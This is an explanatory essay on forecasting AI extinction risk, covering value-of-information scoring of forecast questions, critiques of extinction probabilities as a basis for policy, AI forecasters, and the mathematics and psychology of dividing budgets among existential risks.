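They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their belief. Write U for extinction and C for the event in the question. A simple version of the formula is:

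value of information = P(C) × |P(U given C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U given not C) − P(U)|

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and of an AI-related disaster by 2030 at 10%. If the disaster happens, the extinction forecast rises to 5.5%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.5%. The value of information is the average size of the change, 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 percentage points.

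A much more alarming event would raise the forecast to 30% but has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls only from 1% to 0.97%. The value of information is about 0.06 percentage points. The less alarming question is about 15 times as useful, because the forecaster has a real chance of learning something from it.

If the forecaster is coherent, the two halves of the sum are always equal, because the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Half the value of a question about a disaster therefore comes from the possibility that nothing happens. People who watch for warning signs but don't lower their forecasts when none appear lose that half.

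#### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. For questions with later deadlines, the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance.

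The table gives the five best questions of each kind, scored as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information.

| From the interviews | Score | From forecasting websites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or access | 3.55% | AI passes a Turing test set by a well-known bet | 0.27% |
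| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

The second question in the left-hand column shows how specific such questions have to be. It would resolve as "yes" if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

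The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because people there choose questions that interest them and nobody had tried to make those questions informative about extinction. All the scores are low. Even the best question scores only about 6% of the maximum, and its deadline is 2050. As with the questions from the adversarial collaboration, most of the uncertainty about 2100 would remain after every near-term question had resolved.

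A bigger doubt is that the updates are only eight people's predictions, often made very quickly, of how their own beliefs would change. People may not react as they expect to. In the biosecurity surveys described earlier, experts expected the risk of an epidemic to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on a laboratory test, but a later group's forecast was no higher after AI had done so. Researchers should therefore return to the same forecasters when the questions resolve, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing from 2030.

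The method has an advantage over a list of extinction probabilities because it shows what each side thinks it would see if it were wrong. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts also wanted to know whether AI had reached certain capabilities and whether developers had aligned it. A government could monitor all of these without first deciding which group to believe.

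### Whether governments should use extinction forecasts at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but there are none for AI extinction. The second is to calculate it from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI and governments. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

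Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can make up for the lack of a forecasting method. They argue that skill in forecasting elections may not carry over to something as different as AI extinction, and that a track record is little help in judging how well someone estimates very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

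These figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. In the example, the two forecasters agree on nearly all the events. If every question were about a very rare event, about 300 independent questions would be enough, by the previous section's calculation, to show that a forecaster who always says 1% is guessing too high. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. The objection still holds for forecasters without that habit, because the test couldn't show whether they were right about AI.

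#### Legitimacy and the burden of proof

The two authors are concerned about governments using extinction forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They do not object to such forecasting as research. They argue that a government must be able to explain a restriction to the people it harms, and that it can't do so with a probability nobody can justify. In their view, it should prefer measures that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

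They also give reasons to think the published numbers are too high: people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons the numbers might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions have to prove their case.

The first reader to comment on the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments against restrictions as well as those for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would increase the danger. And if policies should do good even when the risk is negligible, they should also do good when it is high. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't answer the argument about legitimacy. Someone can accept that both estimates are uncertain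 and still think a government needs stronger reasons to forbid something than to permit it.

An official who refuses to give a number but calls a risk "negligible" has still made an estimate, one that nobody can check or compare. Written probabilities at least show when someone's opinion changes and what changed it.

Later results also weakened the essay's advice about whose forecasts to use. Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who did use the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because past research had found that specialists forecast worse. In the results from 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI progress.

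Another reader raised a problem that better forecasters wouldn't solve. Suppose we are sure to deflect any large asteroid. The probability of an impact is then close to zero, but only because of the deflection programme, so it would be absurd to cancel the programme because the risk is low. We can estimate what the asteroid risk would be without human action, but we can't do this for AI, because people build the AI, and companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. A government needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and a single probability of extinction doesn't contain that information.

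#### Tim Harford's version

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026), an economist and columnist, credits Tetlock with making forecasters accountable by defining the event precisely, then setting a deadline and waiting. He drily calls the second step "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans.

Harford mainly argues that an accurate forecast can still leave out what matters. He retells the story of a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been correct, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He also suspects that many predictions are meant to attract attention or build a reputation.

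The mainframe story is a good argument against relying on one number, but a weaker one against forecasting. The planners could have anticipated the problem by asking what share of computing would take place on small machines. Conditional trees are a systematic way to look for such questions.

Harford does see some promise in AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts, because it also covers smaller, observable losses of money and life, which might help us understand larger risks. The blogger titotal doubts this kind of inference in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones. Forecasts of small disasters can test whether forecasters understand misuse and accidents, but they are a much weaker test of whether forecasters understand an AI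 that has no reason to act until it is sure of winning.

### What AI forecasters can and can't add

Having a team of superforecasters answer a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems, which now rival the best humans on ordinary questions, can do it far more cheaply. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, with general-purpose models only about six months behind.

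In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, but this evidence is disputed. *The copier line* reports that Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected that the human scores came from a single survey in July 2024, so the institute was comparing new models with two-year-old human results.

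Good Judgment also found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A model that mostly repeats market prices will score about as well as the market while adding little of its own. Repeating the price may be sensible when a good one exists, but no market offers a reliable price for extinction by 2100.

AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. Alexander's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Extinction forecasts depend more on AI progress than on any other subject, and forecasters who do well on other subjects keep underestimating it.

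Researchers at the institute are trying to test harder kinds of forecast with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can replay the same game many times, change one decision and see how often each outcome follows, whereas in the real world we see only one outcome. Replays could also show whether an AI can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, since a computer can run a game tens of thousands of times. An AI that passed these tests would have shown that it can estimate small probabilities and the effects of decisions, at least in a world with known rules.

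Those are advances on what anyone can test with human forecasters. But an AI's forecast for 2100 gets no more feedback than a person's, and agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right when they learned from much the same text, including the published forecasts of 2022.

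## Deciding whether to address the largest risk first

Suppose a government has made its best estimates of the main extinction risks and has a fixed sum to spend on reducing them. It should often address a smaller risk first if that risk is cheaper to reduce. The case for spending the whole sum on the largest risk is strong only when that risk is very large.

### Why survival chances multiply

To last the century, humanity has to survive every danger it meets. If the dangers are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

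If one risk has a 90% chance of killing everyone and a second, independent risk has a 10% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total to 10%, a cut of 81 percentage points, while removing the smaller one lowers it to 90%, a cut of one point. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it reduces the total risk by 81 times as much.

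Removing a risk only helps if nothing else would have killed everyone anyway. The smaller danger would strike in 10% of futures, but in 90% of those the larger one would strike too, so removing the smaller one saves humanity in 1% of futures. In general, the benefit of removing a risk with probability r is proportional to its odds, r/(1 − r). The odds are 9 for the larger risk and 1/9 for the smaller, which gives the factor of 81.

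This reasoning applies only to disasters that leave almost nothing more to lose. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) contrast them with ordinary risks, where preventing a second disaster can still matter a great deal after the first. If two epidemics each kill a tenth of humanity, the second is still a calamity, so a planner who wants to limit deaths should add up the expected deaths from each.

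The same logic applies across centuries. *Summary: High risk, low reward* points out that a high existential risk makes the future less valuable to protect, because people who survive one catastrophe may soon face another. This lowers the value of preventing each possible catastrophe this century by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which one to work on first, unless work on one of them also makes later centuries safer.

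### Risks of realistic size

Most of the estimates in earlier sections are far below 90%. Ord's *The Precipice* gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years and a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.967, or 87%, so the combined risk is 13%. Removing the AI risk would lower the combined risk by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the pandemic risk would lower it by 3.0.

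Simply adding the risks gives almost the same answer, 10 and 3.3 points, because both are small. Multiplication makes removing the AI risk 3.2 times as valuable as removing the pandemic risk, instead of three times. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord himself warns that his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, combined Metaculus forecasts with some guesses and found a similar relative importance for AI. For synthetic biology, however, the figure was half an order of magnitude lower than Ord's, or about a third as large. (Grilo was estimating extinction alone, while Ord's figures include catastrophes that people survive.)

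Grilo later raised the issue of realistic risk levels in a comment on Elga's forum post about the 2025 study. The study's example problem had three disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thought the real chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%. In that case, a planner can add up the reductions in each risk and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend everything on the risk that a dollar reduces most.

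Elga agreed that multiplication makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord makes this point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Grilo replied that the risks don't even have to be that small and that 10% is low enough. If two risks r₁ and r₂ fall by d₁ and d₂, the chance of surviving both rises by:

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

When neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are between 0.9 and 1. If the reductions are also small, the last term is tiny, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂.

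In Elga's first example, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance slightly is worth 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. In the second example, the first chance is only 80%, and raising it is worth about 24% more. Elga called the difference modest for risks with survival chances above 90%.

The two eventually agreed about the mathematics. Its importance depends on how large a reader thinks the largest risk is, and forecasters' estimates of that risk differ by several orders of magnitude. The table compares reducing the AI risk by one percentage point with reducing a risk close to zero by the same amount.

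| Probability of catastrophe from AI | Value of one point off it, relative to one point off a tiny risk |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100) | 1.004 times |
| 3% (AI experts in 2022, extinction by 2100) | 1.03 times |
| 20% (concerned group in 2023, existential catastrophe by 2100) | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 95% (roughly Yudkowsky's figure, no deadline) | 20 times |

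Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's forecast has a strong mathematical reason to address AI first, even if other risks are several times cheaper to reduce. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' or the 2022 experts' forecasts instead has almost no mathematical reason to do so.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Elga and colleagues give an example of how much the starting point can matter when risks are very large. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The five-point gain helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the 40-point gain only doubles the second.

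If a dollar raises the chance of surviving one risk from s to s + x, it multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + x/s. The next dollar should therefore go wherever it produces the largest proportional gain. The planner has found the best division when one more dollar would produce the same proportional gain on every funded risk, and no larger gain on any unfunded one.

Elga and colleagues assume that each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it. They call the gain from spending the whole budget on one risk its "addressability", and the chance of survival divided by the addressability its "complacency". Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency. Each dollar raises that risk's complacency, and once it has caught up with the next lowest, the two share the money equally until they catch up with a third. In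 symbols, each risk that receives money gets:

v = T/k + (c̄ − c)

Here T is the total budget, k is the number of risks that receive money, c is the risk's starting complacency, and c̄ is the average starting complacency of the k risks.

Suppose there are three disasters, with survival chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and that spending the whole budget of $100 million on any one of them would raise its survival chance by 30 percentage points. The first $67 million should go to the worst disaster, which raises its survival chance to 40%. The remaining $33 million should be split evenly between the first two disasters, which brings both to 45% and leaves nothing for the third.

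| Division of $100 million | Chance of surviving each disaster | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 20%, 40%, 60% | 4.8% |
| Equal shares | 30%, 50%, 70% | 10.5% |
| $50m, $30m, $20m | 35%, 49%, 66% | 11.3% |
| Everything on the worst | 50%, 40%, 60% | 12% |
| $83m, $17m, $0 (the best division) | 45%, 45%, 60% | 12.2% |

When risks are very large and equally cheap to reduce, spending the whole budget on the largest one is nearly as good as dividing it among them in the best possible way. Addressing the largest risk first is therefore a good rule of thumb in such cases.

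#### When the smaller risk should come first

Some risks probably cost more to reduce than others. Ord estimates the AI risk at 10% and the pandemic risk at 3.3%. In a hypothetical case, $1 billion could reduce either the AI risk to 9.5% or the pandemic risk to 2.3%. Spending it on AI would raise the overall chance of survival from 87% to 87.5%, while spending it on pandemics would raise it to 87.9%. The pandemic project should therefore come first, even though the AI risk is three times as large.

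The pandemic project may not remain the better choice as spending grows. Funders usually take the cheapest measures first, so a second billion spent on pandemics might remove only 0.4 points. If AI spending still removes half a point per billion, the second billion should go to AI. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant returns is unrealistic for this reason, and say that their method can allow for diminishing returns if it is made somewhat more complex.

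The size of the AI risk can also reverse the order. If the AI project still removes half a percentage point of risk and the pandemic project removes one point, the AI project becomes the better choice once the AI risk exceeds about 52%. At 95%, removing half a point raises the chance of surviving AI from 5% to 5.5%, a proportional gain of 10%, compared with about 1% for the pandemic project. Two people who agree on what each project achieves could therefore choose to fund different projects first because they estimate the AI risk differently.

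However, the 52% assumes that the AI project always removes half a point. It might instead remove a fixed share of the risk, which is a twentieth if it removes half a point from 10%. It would then remove more than half a point from a larger risk, and would be the better choice once the AI risk exceeds about 17%. If the same money removes the same share of any risk, it removes the most percentage points from the largest one. This is the best argument for starting with the largest risk when all the risks are fairly small.

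But a risk may be large because it is hard to reduce. Someone who worries about AI mainly because developers have no proven way to control very capable systems should probably expect a billion dollars to remove a smaller share of that risk than of a risk engineers already know how to reduce.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a compromise for when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce: the world as a whole should divide its money in proportion to the size of each risk. For his AI and pandemic figures, that means $3 on AI for every $1 on pandemics. When the risks are small, this split is exactly right if each doubling of spending on any risk removes the same share of that risk's original size. A single donor should take account of what others already spend and help bring the total closer to those proportions. If AI already received more than three quarters of the money, the donor's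 next dollar should go to pandemics.

Forecasters have begun to produce the kind of estimate that could replace this guess. The 2025 biosecurity survey and the Delphi study of AI risks both asked experts how likely a disaster would be with and without protective measures. Such figures are more useful for setting priorities than another estimate of the total risk. However, a planner would still need to know what the measures cost, and the disasters they covered are far less severe than extinction.

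### Linked risks and unequal outcomes

All these calculations assume that the risks are independent. The table shows how much this matters for Ord's two figures.

| How the two catastrophes are related | Total risk | Saved by removing the AI risk | Saved by removing the pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them can ever happen | 13.3% | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| They are independent | 13% | 9.7 points | 3.0 points |
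| The pandemic strikes only in futures where AI would cause a catastrophe anyway | 10% | 6.7 points | 0 points |

The last row is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. A world that governs AI badly may also govern biotechnology badly, so both risks would tend to be high in the same futures. The more the risks overlap, the less we gain by removing only the smaller one. Even at these modest risk levels, dependence between the risks can therefore matter much more than the choice between adding and multiplying.

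One risk can also increase another. *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might pose only a small existential risk directly but could raise international tensions and trigger an AI race. Ord puts the direct risk from climate change at one in 1,000. If those tensions also accounted for one percentage point of the 10% AI risk, preventing both them and the direct danger would reduce total existential risk by about 1.1 percentage points, 11 times the reduction from removing the direct danger alone. A planner who ranked risks by their direct size would overlook this indirect effect and put climate change near the bottom.

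A ranking by probability also assumes that the outcomes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk* argues that this holds for most existential catastrophes, because they fall so far short of a flourishing future that the differences between them hardly matter. But it gives two exceptions. A future full of extreme suffering could be much worse than extinction, so a small chance of it might deserve more attention than a larger chance of extinction. And AI could help humanity achieve its potential as well as destroy it. Banning AI might remove as much risk as making it safe, but it would also lose the benefits.

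### The worst-first heuristic

Psychologists have tested whether people favour the largest risk even when they gain nothing by it. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 3,653 participants in total. In most of them, people could win a small bonus only if two independent events both happened, just as someone facing two independent risks must survive both.

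The first experiment had 252 participants. In one example, the two events had chances of 40% and 20%, so the chance of winning was 8%. Participants could raise one of these chances by typing "ab" 45 times. In some rounds the offer was to raise the 40% to 50%, and in others to raise the 20% to 25%. Either improvement brings the chance of winning to 10%, so a consistent person would accept both offers or neither. Across all such pairs, participants accepted 59% of the offers to improve the less likely event and 49% of the offers to improve the more likely one.

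The researchers had expected the opposite, because ten points look like more than five. In the second experiment, they added another one to four percentage points to the improvement for the more likely event, which made it the better offer for the same amount of typing. The 248 participants still accepted it less often, by five to nine percentage points.

Difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain this. In a third experiment, the researchers told 240 participants exactly how much each improvement would raise their overall chance of winning, but a gap of about five points remained. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people see the less likely event as the main obstacle, and that this negative impression affects both how useful an improvement seems and how much they want to make it. They call this habit the worst-first heuristic.

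It also affects decisions about cuts. When 229 participants had to accept a reduction in one of the two chances, 59% chose to reduce the higher one, although both reductions did about the same damage. The effect was strongest in a more realistic scenario, in which 67 managers imagined that their company would earn $100 million if two teams, working on sensors and navigation software for a self-driving car, both finished on time. Of these managers, 87% chose to help the team less likely to finish, although helping either would have raised the chance of success by about the same amount.

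The researchers excluded many people who misunderstood the task or hurried through it. For the second experiment, they aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248. The excluded participants often leaned slightly the other way, apparently because they only compared how many percentage points each option offered. With everyone included, the bias remained statistically significant in seven of the nine experiments. The bias therefore seems to be a mistake that attentive people make once they notice that the two chances depend on each other.

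None of these experiments involved extinction, and the stakes were mostly less than a dollar. Lewis and colleagues suggest that policymakers with the same habit might spend too little on threats that seem less severe but are easier to reduce. If so, the mistake would be especially clear at realistic risk levels, where humanity is likely to survive each risk. Reducing the largest risk by one percentage point would then improve the overall chance of survival only slightly more than reducing any other risk by the same amount, so planners would have little mathematical reason to pay much more for it.

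### Budgets spread too evenly

Elga and colleagues asked about extinction directly, and their participants seemed to make the opposite mistake. In the first experiment, 783 Americans each imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They then divided the money to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each person worked on six problems from a set of 120.

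Participants divided the money among the three risks more evenly than they should have. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The participants' divisions had an average entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best divisions. Those values are equivalent to sharing the money equally among about 2.8 risks and 2.3 risks.

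The researchers seem to have calculated this from the average answer to each problem, which could exaggerate how evenly individuals spread their money. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split that nobody chose. But the average still shows that participants as a group gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

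To see what participants paid attention to, the researchers fitted a simple formula to both their answers and the best possible answers. In the formula, a risk's share rises with its addressability and falls with the chance of surviving it. Participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had (2.39 against 2.98), but gave the chance of survival only about 27% (0.97 against 3.63). They mostly noticed which risks were easy to reduce and paid too little attention to which were most dangerous.

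A second experiment tested whether a clearer presentation would help. The researchers described the same problems to 797 new participants in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. They told another 492 participants the same thing, plus how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to one risk. People can use this multiplier to work out the best way to divide the budget, but neither group did better. The multiplier seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

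These results are a limited guide to real AI policy. The participants were members of the public with an imaginary budget, and the problems included disasters that were almost certain to happen. With small risks, a planner should focus mainly on how much risk each dollar removes, which is what the participants did best. Spreading some of the money across risks also makes sense in practice, because returns diminish. The participants might therefore have done much better on a problem with Ord's probabilities.

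### How people can make both mistakes

One set of results shows people giving the worst risk too much importance, and the other shows them giving it too little money. Both can be true because the researchers judged people's choices by different standards. Lewis and colleagues made the two improvements equally valuable, or made the improvement to the more likely event more valuable, so any preference for improving the less likely event was a bias. Elga and colleagues compared each division of the money with the best one, which often gives most of it to a single risk.

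In the earlier example, a person who divides $100 million into $50 million, $30 million and $20 million favours the worst disaster but still gives it too little, since the best division would give it $83 million. If two projects were equally useful, this person might well choose the one that addresses the worst disaster.

The tasks also encourage different habits. Most participants in the first set of experiments had to accept or reject a single improvement, or choose one of two, and couldn't compromise. A budget can be split, and people who divide money among several options often give each a similar share, which economists call naive diversification. Lewis and colleagues considered whether this habit could explain their own results, since raising the lower chance also makes the two chances more equal. They thought it didn't fit their experiments well, because researchers usually study it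 when people divide a fixed total.

The size of the improvements may matter too. In one of Lewis and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for improving the less likely event weakened as the improvement to the more likely event became relatively larger. Elga and colleagues' problems included disasters that humanity had almost no chance of surviving, where a few extra percentage points can be worth more than dozens elsewhere. People may neglect the worst risk in these cases because the gain looks so small. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

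Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers stop presenting projects one at a time and instead offer decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. In experiments, telling people the overall chance of success didn't remove the worst-first bias. But in a further experiment with 840 participants, Lewis and colleagues described the same choice in two ways. When asked which of two chances to improve, 64% of people picked the lower one, but they split 50–50 when choosing between two complete lotteries that already included those improvements. Complete budgets might therefore help mainly by drawing attention away from the worst single risk, though nobody has yet tried them with officials or with real money.

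## Choosing between a small risk soon and a larger risk later

Which risk is largest depends on the deadline and the outcome. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the risks from nuclear weapons and AI using the same thresholds and deadlines. The table, which draws on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows that the larger risk changes from one column to the next. "Specialists" are 13 nuclear experts in the nuclear rows and about 30 AI experts in the AI rows.

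| Outcome | Forecasters | Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Specialists | Nuclear weapons | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| | | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Specialists | Nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
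| | | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. (Hadshar's summary describes these later gaps as roughly an order of magnitude, which is more than the medians show.) In the specialists' forecasts, AI becomes more likely than nuclear weapons to cause even a catastrophe at some point between 2030 and 2050. But that comparison uses AI specialists' forecasts for AI and nuclear specialists' forecasts for nuclear weapons.

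The deadline matters because nuclear weapons already exist, while dangerous AI does not. The superforecasters' estimates work out to a yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe of about 0.06% before 2031, 0.07% from then until 2050 and 0.04% afterwards. Their yearly risk from AI starts at 0.001% and then rises to about 0.04%. Some forecasters in the tournament doubted that the nuclear risk was steady because they thought the war in Ukraine and the tension between China and the United States made the period to the end of 2024 unusually dangerous. Others called this recency bias.

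The outcome matters when comparing these risks because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI trying to kill everyone could search for them. Forecasters noted that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause.

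With a much lower threshold for harm, AI ranks above nuclear weapons even in the short run. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. The comparison is loose, since the forecasts were made four years apart and the AI event could qualify without any deaths.

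### Halving a small risk or cutting a tenth off a large one

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects, which cost the same, start at the beginning of 2027 and are certain to work. The first would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe before the end of 2030. The second would cut the risk from 2031 to 2050 by a tenth. AIRO's September forecasts put these risks at 0.47% and about 5.5 percentage points, respectively.

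The near project removes 0.235 points of risk before 2031. In about one in 18 of the cases where it prevents a catastrophe, another would happen by 2050 anyway, so it lowers the total risk to 2050 by 0.22 points. The full 0.235 points count if the first catastrophe would leave most people alive. The later project removes 0.55 points, which is more than the entire near risk.

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time. In the rows about delays, the risk is assumed to be spread evenly within each of AIRO's periods.

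| Change in the assumptions | Points removed by the near project | Points removed by the later project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| The later project costs three times as much, so the same money buys a third of it | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| The near project takes two years to start working | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| The later project takes 15 years to start working | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| There is an 80% chance that someone will do the later project just as well in 2031 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
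| The later project keeps working until 2100, and the funder counts the risk up to then | 0.21 | 1.15 |

If the funder counts only the risk before 2031, the later project has no value. If the funder counts risk up to 2050, the later project is 2.5 times as valuable as the near-term project. If the funder counts risk up to 2100, it is more than five times as valuable, provided its effects last.

A short delay does more damage to the near project than to the later one. A two-year delay would use up half the time left before the end of 2030, while an eight-year delay would reduce the later project's value by only a fifth. A government that wants to reduce the risk before 2031 therefore needs measures it can put in place almost at once.

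The chance that the later work can wait is probably the hardest of these assumptions to estimate. It depends on whether someone will have the money and the will to do the work in 2031, and whether starting then leaves enough time. If someone is certain to do it then with the same effect, paying for it now adds nothing, and the funder should start with the near project. The near project is the better choice whenever that chance exceeds about 60%.

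The choice of forecaster can also matter more than all of this. Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years. Halving that would remove 7.5 percentage points, which is more than AIRO's total estimated risk of catastrophe by 2050, though he was forecasting a different event.

#### Surviving the near risk first

Humanity has to survive the near risk before it can face the later one, and people often give this as a reason to start with the near risk. By the previous section's arithmetic, this reason matters only when the near risk is very large. A 0.47% chance that everyone dies before 2031 lowers the value of work on later risks by 0.47%.

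Quick feedback is a better reason to prioritize the near-term risk. Researchers can't tell from a few years without a catastrophe whether a project halved a 0.47% risk, so they need other feedback, such as whether a safeguard holds when testers attack it. A team that learns in 2027 that its safeguard fails can try another, while a team preparing for the AI of 2045 may not find out for years that it prepared for the wrong kind of system.

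### Why early dangers may deserve extra work

The strongest case for working on early dangers is that less work will have been done on them by the time they arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compares safety work for a world where human-level AI comes within 20 years with work for one where it comes in 20 to 70 years. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Under that assumption, an extra year of work does ten times as much good on a problem that will get 100 years of work in total as on one that will get 1,000.

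His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

S stands for AI that comes soon and L for AI that comes later. For each case, p is its probability and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time someone needs the answer. The term n measures how relevant today's work will be. It is usually higher for AI that comes soon, because researchers have a better idea of what that AI will look like.

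Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimate was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI. The medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. Multiplying all three gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though they thought early AI was less likely.

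That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. A second model assumes that work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially. Raising the total by 1% now then leaves it 1% higher when the answer is needed, so the value of new work depends on how much each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

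Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. Even this may be too confident, because the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with everyone's highest.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. The 2026 panel's arrival dates imply about a one in three chance of AGI in the next 20 years and a little under one in two in the 50 years after that, a ratio of about 0.7 instead of 0.22. With the other inputs unchanged, both models would now assign a higher value to work on early AI, by factors of roughly ten and two. But the other inputs must have changed too, because many more people now work on the assumption that AI will come soon, so additional work of that kind is worth less.

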